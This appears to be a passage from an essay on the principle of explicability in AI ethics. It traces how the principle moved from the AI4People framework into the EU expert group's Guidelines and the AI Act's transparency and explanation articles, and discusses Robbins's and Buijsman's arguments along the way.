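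This is a good answer to the claim that the group wanted ethics instead of law, but a weaker one to the claim that the Guidelines delayed legislation. Klöver and Fanta report that the group interrupted its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the Guidelines on time, which gave companies a few more months without new rules. Molavi Vasse’i (2019) replied to Smuha in the same journal with *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, calling the Guidelines a "procrastination" of effective law enforcement. Access Now, a digital rights organisation that had a member in the group, took a position between the two in *Laying down the law on AI*. It supported the Guidelines' aims but insisted that they could only be a first step.

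Floridi's position on law and ethics was close to Smuha's, although he had set it out before the Guidelines existed. In the AI4People paper, Floridi and colleagues argued that obeying the law is necessary but far from sufficient, and compared merely obeying it to playing a game by the rules without playing it well. This does not answer Metzinger's worry that companies would use ethics to keep the rules from being written. The EU adopted binding rules in the AI Act in 2024, so the Guidelines did not prevent regulation, though they may have delayed it.

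## Explicability: from AI4People's fifth principle to the AI Act

Explicability is the clearest sign of AI4People's influence on the Guidelines. The expert group could have taken the other three principles from medical ethics or the EGE, but neither has a separate principle for understanding AI. In footnote 15 of its draft, the group noted that most writers speak of "explainability" and credited the concept of "explicability" to Floridi and colleagues. The group dropped the footnote from the final Guidelines but kept the principle and its name.

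Calls for explicable AI were common. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) lists examples from Microsoft, Google and the Future of Life Institute, and Palladino found the idea among the expert group's members too. The group would probably have asked for some form of transparency without AI4People. It took from AI4People the name "explicability" and the idea of ranking this demand alongside the principles of medical ethics.

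### Why the other principles depend on it

AI4People's argument for explicability starts from a difference between AI and medicine. It is usually clear in medicine who is the doctor and who is the patient, but with AI, according to Floridi and colleagues, people can be either. A small fraction of humanity designs technology that changes the lives of almost everyone else, who therefore need a way to find out how it affects them. The committee gave examples of this concern from all of its six sources except the Montreal Declaration.

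Explicability has two halves. Intelligibility answers the question "how does it work?", and accountability answers "who is responsible for the way it works?" Floridi and colleagues mention creditworthiness among the everyday decisions in which people may come to see AI as a "black box", beyond human understanding and therefore beyond control. A refused loan shows how the other four principles depend on explicability:

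- Beneficence and non-maleficence: the bank needs to know whether the system protects people from debts they cannot repay or shuts out people who would have repaid.
- Autonomy: the bank's managers choose to delegate the decision, and they can only choose sensibly if they know how the system would decide in their place.
- Justice: if the system refused an applicant because of her neighbourhood, someone has to discover this before anyone can hold the bank or the developer responsible.

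The argument is strongest for justice. The bank could learn much about benefits and harms from results alone, for instance by comparing refusal rates between groups. But it would never find out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

AI4People's fourth recommendation applies the principle by calling for a framework that lets individuals obtain "a factual, direct, and clear explanation" of how an AI system made a socially significant decision, especially when something has gone wrong. The committee expected each industry to need its own version. The committee's proposals for redress and for examining algorithmic decisions in court both rely on this framework. Where disclosure would be too dangerous, for example to national security, it suggested zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement cryptographically without revealing the information behind it.

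### The wording in the draft and the Guidelines

In its draft, the AI HLEG gave the principle the subtitle "Operate transparently", which emphasises intelligibility. In footnote 15, it also slightly misdescribes AI4People's concept as a combination of "intelligibility" and "explainability", which mean almost the same thing. This was probably careless wording, since the AI HLEG goes on to mention accountability in the footnote and asks for accountability measures in the main text.

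The group added two ideas that AI4People's account of the principle lacks. One was openness about business models, so that people know what the developers and users of a system intend to do with it. A loan applicant would learn, for example, whether the bank uses its system to avoid bad debts or to steer people towards more expensive loans. The other was informed consent, a central idea in medical ethics. The drafters' account of it was circular, because the same sentence called explicability a precondition for informed consent and called for informed consent to achieve explicability. They also allowed individuals and groups to request evidence of the parameters and instructions behind a decision.

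The Guidelines call for transparent processes, open communication about what a system can do and what it is for, and decisions that are explainable "to the extent possible" to the people they affect, because nobody can properly contest a decision without this information. They also acknowledge that nobody can explain why some "black box" systems produce a particular output. In those cases they allow other measures, such as traceability, auditing and clear communication about the system's capabilities, as long as the system as a whole respects fundamental rights.

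This alternative came from the draft's technical chapter, where the group had written that traceability cannot always show why a system reached a decision but can show how. In the final text, the alternative became part of the principle. This is a loss for the loan applicant, because the bank could provide records and test results without giving a reason for the refusal.

The group also made the demand for explicability depend on the context and the harm an error could do. It contrasted poor shopping recommendations with a system that helps decide whether to release an offender on parole. AI4People had already limited its recommendation to socially significant decisions, so this was less of a change. But the two qualifications can conflict, and the Guidelines do not settle which should take priority. For example, a refused mortgage is serious enough to call for a good explanation, but the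 bank's model may be too opaque for anyone to give one.

### Two requirements from one principle

Two of the Guidelines' seven requirements, transparency and accountability, correspond to the two parts of explicability. The expert group linked transparency directly to explicability and divided the requirement into traceability, explainability and communication. It also moved openness about business models under transparency. It linked accountability to fairness rather than to explicability.

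As a result, explicability in the Guidelines is mostly about intelligibility, and AI4People's combination of intelligibility and accountability is harder to see. The connection remains in the principle of fairness, where the group wrote that people can only challenge a decision if they can identify who is accountable for it and the decision-making process is explicable. This is very close to AI4People's argument about justice.

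The AI HLEG's draft gives an example of why the two belong together. Money may be a sufficient remedy when a system misreads a medical claim and wrongly refuses to reimburse a patient, but the group suggested that when a system discriminates against someone, an explanation and an apology may matter at least as much as money.

### Robbins's objections

Robbins, then at TU Delft, published the best-known criticism of the principle in the same journal as AI4People's paper. In the acknowledgements, Robbins thanks Aimee van Wynsberghe, who had led the work on principles in the draft, for feedback. The article appeared after the Guidelines, but Robbins cites only the draft and so does not address the qualifications added later.

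Robbins argues that whether an explanation is owed depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. A child who hits her brother owes her parents an explanation, but she would not owe one for suddenly starting to dance, and it would be odd to demand that children in general be "explicable". Likewise, a bank should explain why it refused a loan, whether an employee or a machine made the decision.

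A general requirement could also rule out useful systems. Robbins describes software that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected 93 percent of cases, compared with 73 percent for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. The software cannot provide reasons for its alerts, but Robbins sees little risk, because at worst it misses a case that the operator would have had to spot anyway.

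The Guidelines answer part of this by asking for less explanation where errors do less harm. Robbins anticipated that reply and argued that once people specify which decisions need explaining, the principle will "no longer have anything to do with artificial intelligence". This goes too far, because a bank can question an employee about a refusal but may be unable to get an answer from an opaque model. AI makes the old duty to explain decisions harder to fulfil, which is a good reason to include it in guidelines on AI. The emergency software may also not be as harmless as it seems. Robbins mentions a colleague's concern that operators could come to rely on it and miss cases they would otherwise have noticed.

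Robbins's most original argument is a catch-22. Suppose the bank's system can list its reasons for refusing a loan. Those reasons help only if a person can tell acceptable ones, such as a high ratio of debt to income, from unacceptable ones, such as height or skin colour. But if the bank knows which reasons are acceptable, it could write them into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. Robbins therefore concludes that nobody should use machine learning for decisions that require an explanation.

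The weakness of this argument is that people can know which factors are acceptable without knowing how to combine them. A bank may be confident that income, debts and payment history are legitimate considerations but not know how much weight each deserves, and machine learning can estimate the weights from past loans. People can also recognise a bad reason without a complete list of good ones. The catch-22 argument is strongest where the rules are already precise, as with eligibility for a benefit that has fixed income limits.

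Robbins and AI4People also disagree about who should receive the explanation. Robbins wants it to go to the person using the system, because its purpose is to let that person accept or overrule the result, and a loan applicant may not know whether a debt ratio justifies a refusal. AI4People wanted individuals to be able to get an explanation themselves. An applicant who cannot judge the bank's policy may still notice from the explanation that the bank has recorded the wrong income.

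### A means to other principles

Another objection is that explicability is only a means. AI4People's own heading describes it as "enabling the other principles". If an explanation matters because it reveals harm or unfairness, then the four bioethical principles already cover what matters. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* similarly argues that the reasons for wanting explanations demand something that automated systems can hardly provide, so it would be better to judge these systems by their outcomes.

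Buijsman (2026) brings together several replies in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. Some philosophers hold that people need explanations to argue their own case and plan their lives. Others hold that institutions with power over people owe them reasons. On these views, the applicant has a claim to an explanation even if it would not change the bank's decision.

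These replies show that explanations do more than catch errors. But the replies appeal to autonomy and legitimacy, so they do not establish explicability as an independent value. AI4People has a better defence on practical grounds. Explanation serves all four of the other principles, and placing it under just one, as the EGE did with autonomy, makes it easy to forget that it also serves the other three.

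### Accuracy and explanation in recent work

Buijsman also challenges the view that a sufficiently accurate system needs no explanation. In important decisions, a person usually has the final say and may use accurate advice badly. In one experiment, participants tried to identify deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86 percent of the time. When they disagreed with it, they kept their own answer in 72 percent of cases. They were right 55.5 percent of the time without the advice and 53.9 percent with it.

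People can also trust a system too much. In a study of 181 recruiters who assessed job applicants, those using an 85 percent accurate system did worse than those using a 75 percent accurate one, because they put in less effort. Accuracy may also be hard to define in social and evaluative settings, as Buijsman notes, citing a 2025 article by Robbins. This is also a problem for anyone who wants to judge AI by outcomes alone.

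The experiments show that accuracy is not enough, but not that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that common explanation methods, such as scoring how much each input contributed to a result, have brought little or no improvement. Explanations designed for a specific task have done better in a few studies, including one from 2025. Buijsman suspects that most current methods fail because they don't give people a real understanding of the system.

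Buijsman proposes requiring an explanation of the final decision while allowing opaque AI in a supporting role. In one example, a health insurer's system automatically pays out the clearest claims. Employees examine all the others without AI assistance, so a person can explain every rejection. Buijsman agrees with Robbins that the decision is what needs explaining, but would allow more machine learning in the process.

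A bank could copy the insurer by approving straightforward applications automatically and giving the rest to its staff. This would suit loans less well than insurance claims, because an approval can also harm a borrower who turns out to be unable to afford the debt. Buijsman's assumption that nobody needs to contest a favourable decision does not hold for loans.

### Recital 27 and the right to an explanation

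The AI Act refers to the Guidelines in recital 27, part of the non-binding introduction that explains the law's purposes. The recital attributes seven "ethical principles" to the expert group, but these are the seven requirements from the second chapter of the Guidelines. It omits the four higher-level principles, the part of the Guidelines closest to AI4People. Its description of transparency includes traceability and "explainability", the more common word, which AI4People had passed over in favour of "explicability". It lists accountability but does not describe it.

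Two of the Act's binding articles overlap with explicability. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret and use the results appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions covering matters such as accuracy, known risks and human oversight. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the organisation that made a decision about them. This right applies when the decision relied on one of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in the person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

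The Act counts most systems for assessing creditworthiness as high-risk, so both articles matter for the refused loan. Article 13 requires the developer to give the bank information, much as Robbins would want. Article 86 lets the applicant ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right is close to AI4People's fourth recommendation. It also fits Buijsman's proposal, because the bank has to explain its decision but not necessarily every calculation inside the model. Neither article requires informed consent or openness about business models. The Act deals with responsibility mainly through other duties, including record-keeping and human oversight.

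Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Articles 13 and 86 were both due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, including Article 13, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal did not directly postpone Article 86, but the right it grants depends on the rules that define high-risk systems. The current version of Article 113 determines whether these articles already apply to a bank.

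The similarity to AI4People does not show that the Act's explanation rules come from its framework. The Commission's 2021 proposal had a version of Article 13 but no individual right to an explanation. The European Parliament added that right during the legislative process. Data protection law is another likely source. Robbins notes that many people had found such a right in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, while others denied it was there. Floridi co-wrote a 2016 article denying it. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about an automated credit check, that the regulation entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a result.
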